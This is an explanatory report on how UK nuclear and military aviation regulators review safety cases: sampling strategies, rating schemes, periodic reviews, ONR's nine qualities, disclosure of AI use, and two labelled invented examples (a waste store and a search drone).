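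A large submission usually needs several specialists, who should agree at the start who covers what. Otherwise, when a question falls near the boundary between two fields, each inspector may assume the other will deal with it. Suppose an operator has to walk to a valve after a fire and close it by hand. The fire specialist might check how far the fire spreads, and the human factors specialist might check that the operator has enough time, but perhaps neither would check whether smoke fills the corridor to the valve.

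The inspector also checks that the submission is coherent, detailed enough to assess, and appropriate in scope for the stage of the project. Dallas tells inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting a submission that fails to make its case, provided they tell the dutyholder exactly where it falls short. Before rejecting it, they should consider its intended readers, because a document that irritates a regulator may work well for the people who run the plant.

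Next, before reading much of the submission, the inspector works out what it ought to contain, using the legal requirements and relevant good practice (methods that regulators have already judged adequate for similar problems). This is the step most likely to reveal a missing hazard. For a new standby pump, the inspector might expect the submission to cover loss of power, flooding in the pump room, maintenance errors and what happens if the pump is needed while another is under repair. If the submission never mentions flooding, the gap is obvious to the inspector, whereas someone who had started at page one might well have followed its reasoning to the end without noticing.

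Dallas warns inspectors against passive reading for this reason and says that omissions are often the most serious shortcomings. Inspectors should repeat the exercise as they learn more. Differences between their expectations and the text can also reveal unstated assumptions, which inspectors should then test.

The guide also recommends a meeting at which the dutyholder presents its case, because this helps inspectors understand it faster. But a persuasive presentation could easily shape what an inspector expects to find, so it seems safer for inspectors to write down their expectations before the meeting. The method also depends on what the inspector already knows, so it will work less well for a new kind of system, where there is little established practice.

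### Choosing what to sample

Inspectors can seldom read everything, and Dallas does not think they need to. They should review the highest-level claims and arguments broadly, then spend most of their effort on matters that are highly significant, novel or very uncertain. They may also take a few samples from less significant areas. Sampling this way helps them keep sight of the overall argument, which reviewers can lose in the details when they work through the pages in order.

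The guide particularly recommends the "deep thin slice", which means choosing a narrow topic and following it all the way down. To continue with the invented pump, suppose the safety case claims that it will start on at least 999 of every 1,000 demands:

- The inspector follows the reference to a reliability analysis, which takes the figure from the manufacturer.
- The manufacturer's figure turns out to assume a test every month.
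- The site's maintenance schedule specifies a test every three months.
- The maintenance records show that staff missed two of the last eight tests.

The claim now has little support, although each document might look fine by itself. The authors apparently did not compare their assumptions with what the maintenance staff do, and that habit may well affect other parts of the case. According to Dallas, a weakness that turns up in a sample is very unlikely to be isolated. The inspector should take further samples to see how far it extends, but need only check them for that weakness.

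Some of this work has to happen on site, because a safety case may describe an intended state that the plant never quite reached. Inspectors should check specific features against the claims, preferably by looking at the features directly. They should choose the samples themselves where possible, so that the dutyholder cannot steer them towards its best work. When time is short, they should take fewer samples and examine each just as thoroughly.

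Dallas suggests that three or four samples are generally enough for most inspection purposes. Whether they are enough depends on how common the fault is. If half of a site's maintenance records contain the same fault, four picked at random will include at least one faulty record 94% of the time. If only one record in ten contains it, the chance falls to 34%, and the inspector would need 29 records to have a 95% chance of finding one.

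Checking a few samples is a good way to detect a generally careless organisation but a poor way to find a rare mistake. Inspectors can improve their chances of finding one by sampling where they expect trouble, but this helps only if they suspect the right places. The dutyholder's own reviewers therefore have to do the comprehensive checking. If they have done it badly, ONR may discover a general problem in the case without finding every hazard it affects.

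### Queries and verbal assurances

Inspectors raise questions throughout the assessment, and dutyholders may answer them on paper or in a meeting. An engineer might just say, "Yes, we checked that." Dallas advises caution with such answers, and says the inspector should ask to see the evidence if the answer is key to their judgement.

If there is no evidence, the inspector may still accept the assurance if at least one of these conditions holds: the case stands without the assurance; the statement leaves almost no room for misunderstanding; the point is purely factual; ONR established the point during earlier work; or the speaker is personally competent, well informed and authorised to say it, and is not just repeating what someone else said.

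Requiring only one of these is rather lenient, since a badly informed person can still make a clear statement. But for anything central to the case, the guide requires the dutyholder to supply further evidence, even if this means repeating the original work and recording it properly.

The inspector should write down any assurance they accept and name the person who gave it. This makes the claim traceable later, and people probably take more care over statements that carry their names. It also helps stop people from asserting a claim without arguing for it, which is much easier to do in conversation than on paper.

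Dutyholders sometimes respond to a valid concern by asking what would satisfy the inspector. ONR wants its inspectors to be constructive and to explain what the law does and does not require, but the dutyholder must take responsibility for the solution. An inspector who designs the fix will later have to judge their own work. The dutyholder may also learn to write whatever the regulator seems to want, which is one of the habits ONR set out to change with its reset in June 2026.

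### Reaching and recording a decision

The inspector must eventually judge whether the submission is adequate, usually by comparing it with relevant good practice and the qualities that ONR expects of any safety case. In the report, the inspector should state explicitly how far the case meets particular expectations. A general remark that it meets "the intent" of ONR's principles is not enough, because a later reader could not tell what the inspector had checked.

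Inspectors then rate formal submissions for permission as green, amber or red, choosing the rating that fits best overall. Dallas expects most dutyholders to be mostly green.

| Rating | Typical findings | ONR's response |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The case generally meets good practice, with minor shortfalls at most | Recommends permission, gives feedback and expects the dutyholder to manage any improvements |
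| Amber | A significant shortfall, a systematic failure of technical quality, or improvements delivered well past the agreed date | Seeks improvement, considers withholding permission and follows the issue until it is closed |
| Red | Major inadequacies, or failure to deliver improvements that ONR has already raised through enforcement | Demands improvement, withholds permission and, if the case was to support continued operation, directs a shutdown |

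Inspectors discuss serious concerns early with the colleague responsible for the permission decision. That colleague may require the dutyholder to complete an improvement first, or may let the activity go ahead while the dutyholder carries out an agreed plan. If inspectors find that staff are not following the procedures claimed in the case, the site inspector decides whether to take enforcement action.

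The rating applies to the submission as the dutyholder first formally presented it. If ONR's questions lead to major improvements, ONR may grant permission, but the rating does not rise. This seems right to me, because otherwise a dutyholder could submit poor work, let ONR find the faults and finish with a green rating, and nobody would ask why its own reviewers had missed them. Dallas directs the follow-up at that failure of internal review. Simple answers to requests for clarification do not count against the dutyholder, and ONR does not rate early drafts, so dutyholders have little reason to avoid talking to ONR early.

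ONR logs issues in a database and tracks them until they are closed. The dutyholder should also record what it did about each finding from peer review and independent assessment. A finding can be closed before the problem is solved, for instance when someone issues a new procedure that nobody follows. ONR therefore expects the dutyholder to confirm that staff completed the action and that it worked.

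An inspector needs to keep a good record of the assessment itself, because an accident may happen years later, when the inspector has forgotten the details or left. Colleagues, a court or a public inquiry may review the inspector's judgement. The inspector would have to show that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have carried out a similar assessment. This discipline is useful, but it could also tempt inspectors to spend more effort on a defensible file than on the plant.

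These records go into ONR's internal systems, and Dallas sets no general rule about publishing them. For periodic reviews, ONR's 2026 guide says it may publish its assessment and regulatory intentions and issue press releases. This leaves ONR a lot of discretion, so outsiders cannot count on seeing the reasoning behind a decision.

### Keeping an approved case up to date

Approval applies to the plant as the safety case describes it, but that description can become outdated when engineers replace equipment, inspections find unexpected damage, or new analysis changes what people know about a fault. ONR expects the dutyholder to put every resulting change to the safety case through a formal change-control process. The process also covers the practical consequences, so that a revised analysis leads to revised operating limits, instructions, maintenance or training where needed. The dutyholder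 should mark superseded documents and archive them.

Change control is the main everyday defence against a safety case going unused and out of date. It works badly for changes that nobody proposes, such as gradual corrosion or the retirement of experienced staff, because nothing prompts anyone to start the process. Reviewers can also approve a long series of individually sensible modifications without considering their combined effect.

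A periodic safety review is supposed to catch these slower changes. The dutyholder compares the facility with current standards and checks whether the safety case is still valid and whether people follow it. It then judges whether the equipment and the organisation can keep the facility safe until the next review. The topics ONR recommends, which it draws from the International Atomic Energy Agency, include the actual condition of equipment, ageing and obsolescence, accidents and experience elsewhere in the world, leadership, and emergency arrangements.

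Licence condition 15 sets no interval for these reviews. ONR would not expect more than ten years between them without a robust justification, and it can direct a dutyholder to carry one out. A civil reactor normally has its first review within ten years of fuel loading. The guide gives this illustrative timetable for a high-hazard installation:

| Time | Dutyholder | ONR |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 years before submission | Has finished its plan and can provide a timetable | May discuss the scope and its expectations |
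| About 1 year before | Has identified significant improvements or further analysis and begun the work | Warns of problems it anticipates |
| Submission | Presents the review and a progress report on improvements | May start its own assessment |
| About 9 months after | Receives any findings from ONR | Provides its findings, if it assessed the review |
| About 1 year after | Should usually aim to have finished the necessary safety improvements; confirms its programme for dealing with ONR's findings | Confirms its view of the review and its regulatory intentions |
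| About 15 to 18 months after | | May publish its assessment |
| About 3 years after | Confirms that all outstanding work is complete, except where agreed otherwise | May produce a close-out report |

The early dates leave time to find a problem and start fixing it before the final report. Without them, a dutyholder might discover at the last moment that it needs two years of new analysis. But the whole process takes about five years, and a dutyholder that did nothing between reviews would leave slow changes unexamined for about another five. ONR therefore accepts continuous review, in which the dutyholder examines each topic on its own schedule but must still draw the results together every ten years.

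A periodic review fails if it only describes existing procedures and declares them adequate. ONR asks for a self-critical account of strengths and shortfalls, and tries to encourage candour. If a dutyholder openly identifies a shortfall and offers credible short-term and long-term measures, ONR should usually be able to avoid using its formal powers. This gives the dutyholder less reason to hide shortfalls, although ONR can still take formal action if a shortfall is serious or the response is inadequate.

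A review can also fail through delay, because the plant may continue to run while everyone waits. Dallas treats a severe delay as grounds for a red rating when a major shortfall is already known and the late submission is supposed to justify continued operation. ONR also expects the dutyholder to act immediately on any major shortfall that compromises safety, whether or not the review is finished. A dutyholder that cannot justify running the plant for the whole of the next period needs an adequate case for the time being and a plan for shutting down safely by the necessary date.

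## Checking the content against the UK nuclear regulator's nine qualities

Inspectors who work out what a safety case should contain before reading it can start from a general list. In its June 2026 guide *Safety cases* (NS-TAST-GD-001), ONR asks for nine qualities: a nuclear safety case should be accurate, usable, complete, evidential, robust, integrated, balanced, forward-thinking and implementable. An appendix lists typical expectations for each quality alongside symptoms of poor cases that ONR has drawn from experience.

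The nine qualities have to fit everything from a reactor to a waste store, so they can't specify which hazards an inspector should look for. They are more useful for spotting faults in a safety case's reasoning or writing. The guide also reprints Haddon-Cave's and Kelly's lists of pitfalls.

### The principles behind the list

The guide helps inspectors apply ONR's Safety Assessment Principles. Eight of these, SC.1 to SC.8, deal with safety cases. ONR's 2026 draft of the principles covers much the same subjects as the 2014 edition but in a different order, so anyone who cites "SC.5" has to name the edition.

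| Principle | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| SC.1 | Production process | Purpose |
| SC.2 | Outputs of the process | Ownership |
| SC.3 | Lifecycle | Production process |
| SC.4 | Characteristics | Lifecycle |
| SC.5 | Optimism, uncertainty and conservatism | Characteristics |
| SC.6 | Content and implementation | Content and implementation |
| SC.7 | Maintenance | Uncertainty and conservatism |
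| SC.8 | Ownership | Maintenance |

Under the 2014 version of SC.4, a safety case should be "accurate, objective and demonstrably complete for its intended purpose". The longer list of qualities appeared only in the supporting guide. The draft moves all nine into the principles, as SC.5.

The 2014 version of SC.1 calls for dutyholders to design their process for producing safety cases with the concepts that engineers use for highly reliable systems. In practice, ONR looks for a manual that identifies how the process could fail and what would catch the failure. The draft drops this idea and calls only for a process in proportion to the risk, with suitable independent review and challenge.

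### The nine qualities

ONR supplies the expectations and symptoms but leaves inspectors to decide what would settle a doubt, so the requests in the last column are suggestions.

| Quality | What ONR expects | Telling symptoms | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | The case matches the plant, people and processes as they are now | It describes the design instead of the plant as built; nobody has considered the modifications together | The list of modifications, and a walk round the plant to look at a few |
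| Usable | Operators, maintainers and managers can find and understand what they need | Language that users can't follow; a summary report full of detail | The results of a trial in which users worked from the case |
| Complete | It covers every operating mode, fault, hazard and safety function | Unrealistically low fault frequencies; superficial treatment of human factors; ALARP reasoning added at the end | The table of faults, and the dated study of options |
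| Evidential | Verifiable evidence supports the claims, and the key assumptions are explicit | Poorly supported claims that operators will act in time; expert judgement without challenge | Timed exercises, and a recalculation with the main assumption changed |
| Robust | The design follows sound safety principles, such as several independent barriers | Probabilities or procedures make up for weak engineering | The barriers against one serious fault, with evidence that a single failure can't defeat two of them |
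| Integrated | It covers dependencies on other facilities and services, and links to cases for security and other purposes | No route map between documents; unsupported claims about power or water | Test records from whoever supplies the service |
| Balanced | It is as open about weaknesses and uncertainties as about strengths | A "good news culture"; fixable shortfalls deferred without a firm date | The known weaknesses, and the previous action plan |
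| Forward-thinking | It considers the whole life of the facility, including waste and decommissioning | An old plant assessed as if it were new | Surveys of its condition and forecasts of its remaining life |
| Implementable | It identifies the limits, instructions, maintenance and training that make the claims true | Requirements scattered through the text; key measures missing from the plant | One schedule of requirements, and the work instructions for a sample of them |

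The table of faults, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation calls a fault schedule in its 2022 guide, lists each fault that could start an accident. It also gives each fault's expected frequency, its consequences if nothing intervenes, and the safety measures against it. An inspector can check the table for empty cells, or for hazards listed separately although one can cause the other, such as an earthquake and a tsunami.

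Usability can suffer when people review and approve a large case's many documents one at a time, because everyone may assume that the whole works if each part has a signature. The 2022 guide also distinguishes between a technically sound case and one that is fit for purpose, and attributes some of the difference to the lack of a usability test before sign-off.

Robustness depends largely on "defence in depth", the use of successive barriers so that if one fails, a later one can compensate. ONR describes five levels, from prevention by good design to emergency response after a release. Safety case authors who can't show that a barrier is strong enough sometimes rely on a low probability or an elaborate procedure instead. There may be good technical reasons for this, but the 2022 guide tells inspectors to always give it extra scrutiny.

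### Reasoning that comes after the decision

The symptoms ONR lists include ALARP arguments that authors "bolted on" after the decisions had been made. The problem is easy to miss because the argument may be correct when it is written. ALARP weighs the cost of a safety measure against its benefit, and building the plant changes that cost.

Suppose a thicker wall has a safety benefit worth £100,000. It would cost £50,000 to include at the design stage and £2 million to add once the building is finished. The dutyholder would have to include it in the first case but could probably refuse in the second. A dutyholder who builds first and compares costs and benefits afterwards can therefore justify leaving out the thicker wall without making a false statement.

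The 2014 principles require a case to document all the options considered, the criteria for choosing between them and the reasons for discarding the rest. ONR also expects the study of options to be a formal step in producing the case. An inspector can ask for that study and compare its date with the date the dutyholder froze the design or ordered the equipment. For a 40-year-old plant, some of the argument has to be retrospective, and the useful question is what the dutyholder could still do.

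A related mistake is to treat meeting a numerical target as proof that risk is ALARP. The 2022 guide listed this as a common problem, but the 2026 list leaves it out. Under the draft principles, inspectors should not seek improvements once risk is below a "regulatory focus level", provided the risk estimate is credible. For an individual's risk of death from accidents at the site, the level is one in a million a year. The dutyholder's legal duty still applies below that level, but ONR would not normally ask further questions.

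This makes the credibility of the estimate more important, since a wrong estimate could end the scrutiny. ONR's consultation document (ONR, 2026) also proposes raising some of the levels. The level for a dose to someone off the site in normal operation would rise from 0.02 to 0.1 millisieverts a year. ONR intends to update this framework again after a government expert panel reports on the tolerability of nuclear risk.

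### Expert judgement and probabilistic analysis

Every nuclear safety case needs some expert judgement, because some events are too rare or too dangerous to test. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) describes the problem of judgement without enough rigour and challenge, especially when experts are aiming for a positive answer. In the 2022 guide, ONR observes that judgement in safety cases usually supports the claim and avoids further work. Honest experts should sometimes conclude that a claim fails unless the plant is improved.

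An inspector can count how many of the expert judgements in a case favour the dutyholder. If there are 30 and all of them do, the inspector should ask whether anyone recorded an unfavourable one. For an important judgement, the inspector could ask who made it, what information they had, who challenged it and what would have changed their mind. A second expert could also answer the same question before seeing the first expert's answer.

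Probabilistic safety analysis combines the failure rates of equipment and people to estimate how often an accident would happen. It helps show which faults contribute most to the risk. ONR objects when safety cases use the result to justify doing nothing and don't explain its limitations. The analysis can look impressive even when its data are scarce or unreliable, and managers who read only the summary may never find out.

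A nuclear industry guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Appropriate Conservatism in Safety Cases* (2015), describes an author who knew of two fires at a facility in the previous ten years. The author argued that preventive steps had dealt with the problem, then used a frequency of one fire in 10,000 years. The recorded rate was about one in five years, so the author's figure would be right only if the preventive steps stopped 1,999 of every 2,000 fires.

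Two fires are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but even the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval is about one fire in 40 years, far above the author's figure. An inspector could ask where each important frequency came from and how wide its uncertainty range is. If a frequency ten times higher would change the decision to do nothing, the dutyholder needs good evidence that the frequency isn't that high.

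### Shortfalls in an undated plan

ONR wants a safety case to be candid about its shortfalls, and a case may admit one and promise to deal with it in a "forward action plan". But if the dutyholder could readily fix the problem, an uncertain timescale is a sign of an unbalanced case, because the claim depends on work that nobody has done.

A credible plan has a date, someone responsible for it, enough money, and measures to control the risk in the meantime. The inspector can also ask for the plan from the previous issue of the case. If the same item appears in both, the new promise deserves little weight. In the draft principles, ONR similarly wants inspectors to be cautious when a dutyholder keeps extending a period of heightened risk because it hasn't finished the necessary work. ONR also doesn't accept a short duration as the only justification for the heightened risk.

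### Uncertainty and margins

Being conservative means erring on the safe side. In the Safety Directors Forum's example, an analyst might put a worker's dose in an accident at 60 millisieverts when the best estimate is 15. ONR expects a case to identify its uncertainties and allow for them with appropriate conservatism, but without adding excessive margins.

Margins can grow quickly because analysts often multiply them. If three inputs to a dose calculation are each ten times worse than the best estimate, the calculated dose is 1,000 times too high. At one facility, the dutyholder installed an interlock to keep people away from fuel on a ramp. When staff tested it with real fuel, the door still opened, because the radiation was too weak to trip the interlock or be of any real concern.

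Excessive margins can also make people less safe. Maintenance workers may receive radiation doses while testing equipment that guards against an exaggerated accident, and a complicated case can delay the removal of old waste. The Forum represents operators, who pay for the margins, so it has an interest in this argument. But ONR's 2026 list includes both insufficient conservatism and excessive conservatism without justification.

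Waste is a good example of the opposite danger, because a few containers may hold far more radioactivity than the rest. The Forum gives figures for 10,000 consignments:

| Measure | Alpha activity (GBq) |
|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3 |
| 90th percentile | 2.0 |
| 99th percentile | 3.4 |
| Highest so far | 29 |

Suppose an accident with a consignment at the 99th percentile would give a worker 19 millisieverts, just under a threshold of 20 for more demanding analysis. The same accident with the highest consignment would give about 160 millisieverts. The Forum suggests treating the top 1% as a separate group, perhaps with an extra safety measure. This avoids designing the whole store around one unusual container while still dealing with that container.

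Inspectors also need to watch for margins that authors use twice. An analyst might double the assumed heat from some waste because nobody has measured it well. Later a cooling fan proves too small, and the author argues that the doubled figure leaves plenty of room. If the dutyholder still hasn't measured the waste, the margin is needed to cover that uncertainty and can't also make up for the fan. An inspector can ask for a list of the main margins and their purposes. The 2022 guide adds that the greater the uncertainty, the less scope there is to "claw back" a margin.

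### Why inspectors can't insist on a notation

ONR tells inspectors not to insist on any particular approach or notation, and to focus on whether logical argument and evidence show that the plant is safe. The format should suit the people who run the plant, and a required diagram could look complete even if the argument was poor.

This freedom makes some cases harder to review, because the inspector may have to reconstruct the argument from several reports. If they can't, they can object that the case isn't usable or evidential, whatever its format. The 2022 guide also warned that it might be inappropriate to assess a case at all until its top-level claims were clear, but the 2026 guide doesn't include that warning.

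### What changed in 2026

The taskforce behind ONR's reset found nuclear regulation "overly complex" and too concerned with process, according to the UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs*. ONR nevertheless says the new guide makes no fundamental change to the standards it expects, apart from new guidance on artificial intelligence.

A comparison of the two versions mostly supports this. The 2022 guide listed eight qualities. ONR renamed "valid" as "accurate" and "intelligible" as "usable", and added "implementable", which combines expectations that the older guide had spread across several places. The symptoms now also include needlessly repeating analysis already done for another purpose.

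The cuts remove some useful explanation. The 2022 guide explained in more detail how each fault arises, and advised people to "assume it's unsafe until proven safe". The new list often reduces a paragraph to one line. An experienced inspector can probably fill in the rest from memory, but a new inspector might learn more from the old appendix.

### Disclosing the use of AI

ONR now expects a safety case to disclose where and how the dutyholder used AI, including any safety-significant use in drafting text, building arguments or analysing safety. The dutyholder should apply appropriate oversight to satisfy itself that the material is suitable for its purpose and that safety is assured.

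These are initial expectations, pending the new principles. They follow ONR's (2024) policy, which is based on the government's five principles for regulating AI, including transparency and accountability. The draft principles keep the duty of oversight but call for disclosure where AI has had a "substantial influence" on content or analysis. People could dispute whether that covers a chapter that an AI tool drafted and an engineer then heavily edited.

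ONR doesn't specify who should check the material or how, but its other expectations partly answer this. A dutyholder must understand its own case, including the assumptions and limits, so an inspector can ask the responsible manager to explain an argument that AI helped to write. Analytical methods must be fit for purpose, so a dutyholder that used AI in a calculation should be able to show how the method performed on problems with known answers. Someone who knows the plant should have checked the factual statements in AI-drafted text against the original sources, and the inspector can ask what errors they found.

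ONR discloses in its consultation document that it also used AI, with human oversight, to help draft the revised principles.

### An invented example: a small waste store

The following case is invented. A site has been stacking drums of radioactive waste two high in a small store. It now wants to stack them three high, so that it can empty another building. In shortened form, its safety case makes these statements:

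1. The store will hold up to 500 steel drums.
2. A drum dropped from the top tier will not leak, because the manufacturer dropped ten new drums from a greater height and none leaked. If one did leak, the building and its filters would contain the release.
3. The waste gives off heat. If the main fan fails, an operator will start the standby fan within eight hours, before the heat can damage the drum seals.
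4. Both fans use the site's electricity supply. A backup generator can run either of them, and the site tests it every month.
5. Extending the building so that the drums could stay two high would cost £2 million, grossly more than the safety benefit. Stacking them three high is therefore ALARP.
6. Last year's survey found corrosion on 12 of the 60 drums inspected. The site will address this through its forward improvement plan.
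7. The store will close in 2045. An attached plan explains how staff will retrieve the drums and where they will go.

The case is short and clear, so it seems usable, although the inspector should check that with the operators. It includes more than one barrier, which is a good start on robustness, and identifies its dependence on electricity. To test whether the case is properly integrated, the inspector could check the generator's test records and what else the generator has to power during a blackout.

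The inspector finds the first planted fault by comparing statements 2 and 6. The drop tests used new drums, but a fifth of the drums in the survey had corroded. If the sample is representative, a full store would contain about 100 corroded drums. The case is neither accurate nor evidential on this point, and although it includes a plan for 2045, it isn't forward-thinking about ageing. The inspector could ask for tests or analysis of drums as corroded as the worst in the store.

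The second fault is in statement 3. The inspector asks how the operator would know that the fan had stopped, and learns that the fan has no alarm. Nobody visits the store between 5 p.m. on Friday and 8 a.m. on Monday, a gap of 63 hours. The operating instructions don't mention the eight-hour limit. The claim isn't implementable until the site installs an alarm, adds the limit to the instructions and shows that someone can respond in time.

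Statement 5 contains the third fault, which the inspector can't confirm from the text alone. The purchase records show that the site ordered taller lifting equipment in March, but the options study is dated September. The study compares the chosen scheme with one expensive alternative and ignores cheap ones, such as keeping the most radioactive drums on the bottom tier or putting shock-absorbing material on the floor. The case is incomplete because it doesn't show that the site considered what else it could reasonably do.

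The fourth fault is the promise in statement 6. The site deserves some credit for reporting the corrosion, but the plan has no date and no temporary restriction on moving the damaged drums. The inspector asks for the previous plan and finds the same item there. The case isn't balanced, because it includes the weakness but is otherwise written as if the drums were sound.

The inspector should settle whether a dropped drum can leak before returning to the £2 million cost. If it can't, keeping the stacks low has almost no safety benefit, and nearly any cost will look grossly disproportionate. Once the site accepts that a corroded drum might leak, the benefit increases and the site has to redo the ALARP comparison.

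## Questioning the owner at each stage in UK military aviation

In the waste store example, the site ordered its lifting equipment six months before it studied the alternatives, and the inspector learned this from a finished safety case. UK military aviation tries to question such decisions earlier. Its guidance lists questions for reviewers to ask one named owner at four stages, the first of which comes before the MOD has chosen an aircraft.

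### Why the rules changed

Years after the Nimrod Review, many safety cases for military aircraft still had the faults Haddon-Cave described. Audits by the Military Aviation Authority found that people poorly understood the purpose of safety cases, especially when the MOD was buying new equipment. The team buying the equipment often led the work on the safety case. People also used the term "safety case" loosely. Some called an assessment of the equipment alone the "equipment safety case" and then confused it with the safety case for the whole air system.

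The MAA hired Niteworks, a partnership between the MOD, industry and academia, to study how the MOD's purchasing process connected with its safety cases. In October 2016, Niteworks recommended an explicit argument, tied to a defined context and maintained for the aircraft's whole life. The argument should also cover all eight of the MOD's "lines of development", since an aircraft with an excellent engine can still be dangerous if crew training is underfunded. The eight are training, equipment, personnel, information, concepts and doctrine, organisation, infrastructure, and logistics.

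The Military Aviation Authority (MAA) accepted the recommendations and in 2019 issued a rewritten Regulatory Article 1205 with the first edition of its Manual of Air System Safety Cases. According to the MAA's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), one of the biggest changes was the formal requirement to apply the safety case throughout the aircraft's life, starting at the concept phase.

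The current issue of the article dates from 2022. The Military Aviation Authority's *Notice of Authorized Amendment* for that issue lists an extra review when someone applies to register an aircraft, independent assurance before it enters service, and a yearly check by the operator. The current manual dates from 2023, when the Authority's staff corrected only its formatting. The Authority changed neither text when it amended several neighbouring rules in June 2026.

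The manual is slightly out of date with the article it supports. Its tables still show the MAA endorsing the two early reports, but under the article the future operator endorses them and the MAA scrutinises them. Where the manual and the article differ, a reviewer should follow the article.

### Five facets and four stages

The model's central claim is that the air system is safe to operate and that people are operating it safely. The Military Aviation Authority places five "facets" around this claim, and a reviewer can examine each one separately.

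| Facet | What it covers | A question for the owner of an aircraft in service |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The aircraft's configuration, its tasks and its environment | Does actual or planned use differ from intended use? |
| Hazards managed | Finding, analysing and reducing hazards across all eight lines of development | Which controls are weak, and why is the risk still acceptable? |
| Regulatory compliance | The rules, and every waiver, exemption or approved alternative | Who is responsible for resolving each departure from the rules? |
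| Confidence | Whether competent people produced the evidence and independent people tested it | What did the last independent review find, and what have you done about it? |
| Effective safety management | Whether the organisation's routines for managing safety work in practice | What weaknesses did the last review of those routines find? |

Context comes first because the hazards depend on it. The manual has a checklist of things that contribute to risk, including night flying, ice, dust, formation flying and landing on ships. The riskiest activities, such as air-to-air refuelling, need an explicit argument of their own. An owner can make them a separate module of the case, since their special precautions easily get lost in a general argument about the whole aircraft.

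The same five facets apply at each stage, but the questions change. The table combines the manual's stages with the checks in the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1205*.

| Stage | Owner | What the case should show | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline business case | Senior responsible owner | People could manage the aircraft safely throughout its life | Independent reviewers; the future operator, who endorses it; the MAA, which scrutinises it |
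| Full business case | Senior responsible owner | Safety has influenced the design or the choice of aircraft | The same three |
| Development flying | Whoever is accountable for the test flights | The test flights are safe in their own limited context | The MAA, before it activates the aircraft on the military register |
| Service | Whoever is accountable for operating the aircraft | The aircraft is safe to operate, and people are operating it safely | Independent reviewers before service; the MAA before activation; the operator every year |

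At each business case, the MOD's investment committee decides whether to commit money. The committee's papers include the MAA's scrutiny statement, so a serious doubt about the safety case should reach people who can refuse funding. The MAA also reviews a report on the case when the project applies to register the aircraft.

### Who owns the case

A safety case has only one owner at a time. While the MOD is buying an aircraft, the case belongs to the senior responsible owner, who is accountable for the whole programme. Ownership passes to the operator before flying the aircraft in service puts anyone's life at risk. In the armed forces, the new owner is an "operating duty holder", who is personally responsible for managing risk to life. When a contractor operates the aircraft, its accountable manager for military flying has the same job.

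The duty holder owns the safety case because they can see both how the aircraft is designed and how it is used, and can stop the flying. The manufacturer knows the design best and supplies much of the evidence, but it doesn't decide where the aircraft flies, who flies it or whether a mission is worth the risk. Many hazards also involve both design and use. The Military Aviation Authority points out that containing a threat from the design may depend on an operating procedure, while containing a likely human error may depend on a design feature. In its experience, people often miss these connections.

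The duty holder also signs a "safety statement", a personal declaration that every risk to life is ALARP and tolerable in a defined context. The statement must list any concerns about the case. The duty holder then presents it to a more senior duty holder, which makes it harder to treat the case as the contractor's job.

Before the purchase, the future operator must endorse both early reports and any decision that could affect the later safety argument. This protects the operator from inheriting a problem that someone else created to save money. The protection is weaker if nobody has appointed the future duty holder yet, because a suitable representative can then endorse the reports instead but will not bear the consequences.

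Two squadrons that use the same type of aircraft differently may need separate safety cases under separate owners, though the cases can share much of the evidence. Test flying always has its own case, because an argument that relies on expert crews and closely controlled conditions does little to show that an ordinary crew would be safe in bad weather.

### How the questions work

A tick-box review might ask whether the project has a hazard log. The answer is nearly always yes, and the reviewer learns very little. The Military Aviation Authority instead tells owners to describe, demonstrate or justify something. Some of its most searching questions, paraphrased, are:

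- Which safety requirements has the project dropped or given a lower priority, and what does the future operator think about that?
- Which controls are weak, and how much depends on them?
- Who owns each weak control, and how will you hold them to account?
- Have safety reports supported or contradicted your view of how well the controls work?
- If actual use has departed from intended use, who authorised it, is it temporary, and how will you resolve it?

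Several of these questions are worded as if a weakness exists. At every stage, the questions on confidence include one about the "principal areas of concern" in the other four facets. An owner can answer "none", but that would be a striking claim about a complex military aircraft, and a reviewer would naturally ask how the owner knows.

Other questions in the framework are much easier to answer. One is when the safety management system was last reviewed, which needs only a date. The next two are what weaknesses the review found and how far the recovery plan has got. The same three questions appear at all four stages, so a reviewer can see whether an old weakness is still there.

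The framework describes the state the safety case should have reached at each stage. It has no model answers or pass mark, so the reviewer has to judge whether the owner's answers show that the case has reached that state.

### An invented search aircraft

Suppose the armed forces want an uncrewed aircraft, the Plover, to search for people lost at sea. It will take off from a coastal airfield and fly over a village on its way out. The lowest-risk drones don't need a safety case, but the Plover is heavy enough to hurt people on the ground, and the MAA has put it in a category that needs one.

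At the outline business case, a reviewer asks how much the Plover's future users helped to define its context. The senior responsible owner could say that the project "engages with all relevant stakeholders". This is evasive because it names nobody and gives the reviewer nothing to check. A good answer would be that two operators and a maintainer from the search squadron worked through the context checklist in May. They pointed out that most winter searches take place in cloud at around freezing point, so the owner added icing to the list of hazards and ice protection to the requirements. If the reviewer gets the evasive answer, the project can still correct this with a day's meeting and a few lines in a document.

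A completely new kind of aircraft may have no experienced users to invite, so the article suggests assembling a group of suitably qualified people instead. It also says the case should cover safety technology used elsewhere in aviation, such as collision warning systems, and justify leaving any of it out.

By the full business case stage, the MOD has a preferred bidder. The company designed its aircraft to survey deserts, and the wings have no ice protection. The reviewer asks which safety requirements the project has dropped, because "The specification contains all essential safety requirements" could still be true if someone reclassified ice protection from essential to desirable last month.

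A candid owner would say that the project dropped it to save £3 million and will fit an ice detector instead. The future duty holder has endorsed this on condition that nobody launches the Plover when ice is forecast. RA 1205 allows this kind of substitution, but the report has to show the extra measures. The squadron will need good forecasts, new training and a rule about when to turn back, all of which cost money.

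The reviewer could object that the Plover would then miss a third of searches in winter, when people most need it. Nobody has signed the contract yet, so the MOD can still pay for ice protection or choose another bidder. A year later, the same change would mean renegotiating with a company that has already started building the aircraft.

The test flights take place over an empty area of sea, under a separate safety case. A reviewer asks how anyone will check the manufacturer's data independently, and whether the data come from conditions like those in service. The ice detector has worked without a fault on 300 flights. An evasive answer would mention only that record, while a good answer would add that all 300 flights were over desert, so they are no evidence that the detector works in ice. The independent testers plan to test it in a refrigerated wind tunnel.

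They find that the detector gives its warning four minutes late. Engineers can still move the sensor or rewrite the software, and the duty holder can set stricter limits on where the aircraft may fly. Redesigning the wings at this point would probably delay the Plover by years, so in practice the basic design stays as it is.

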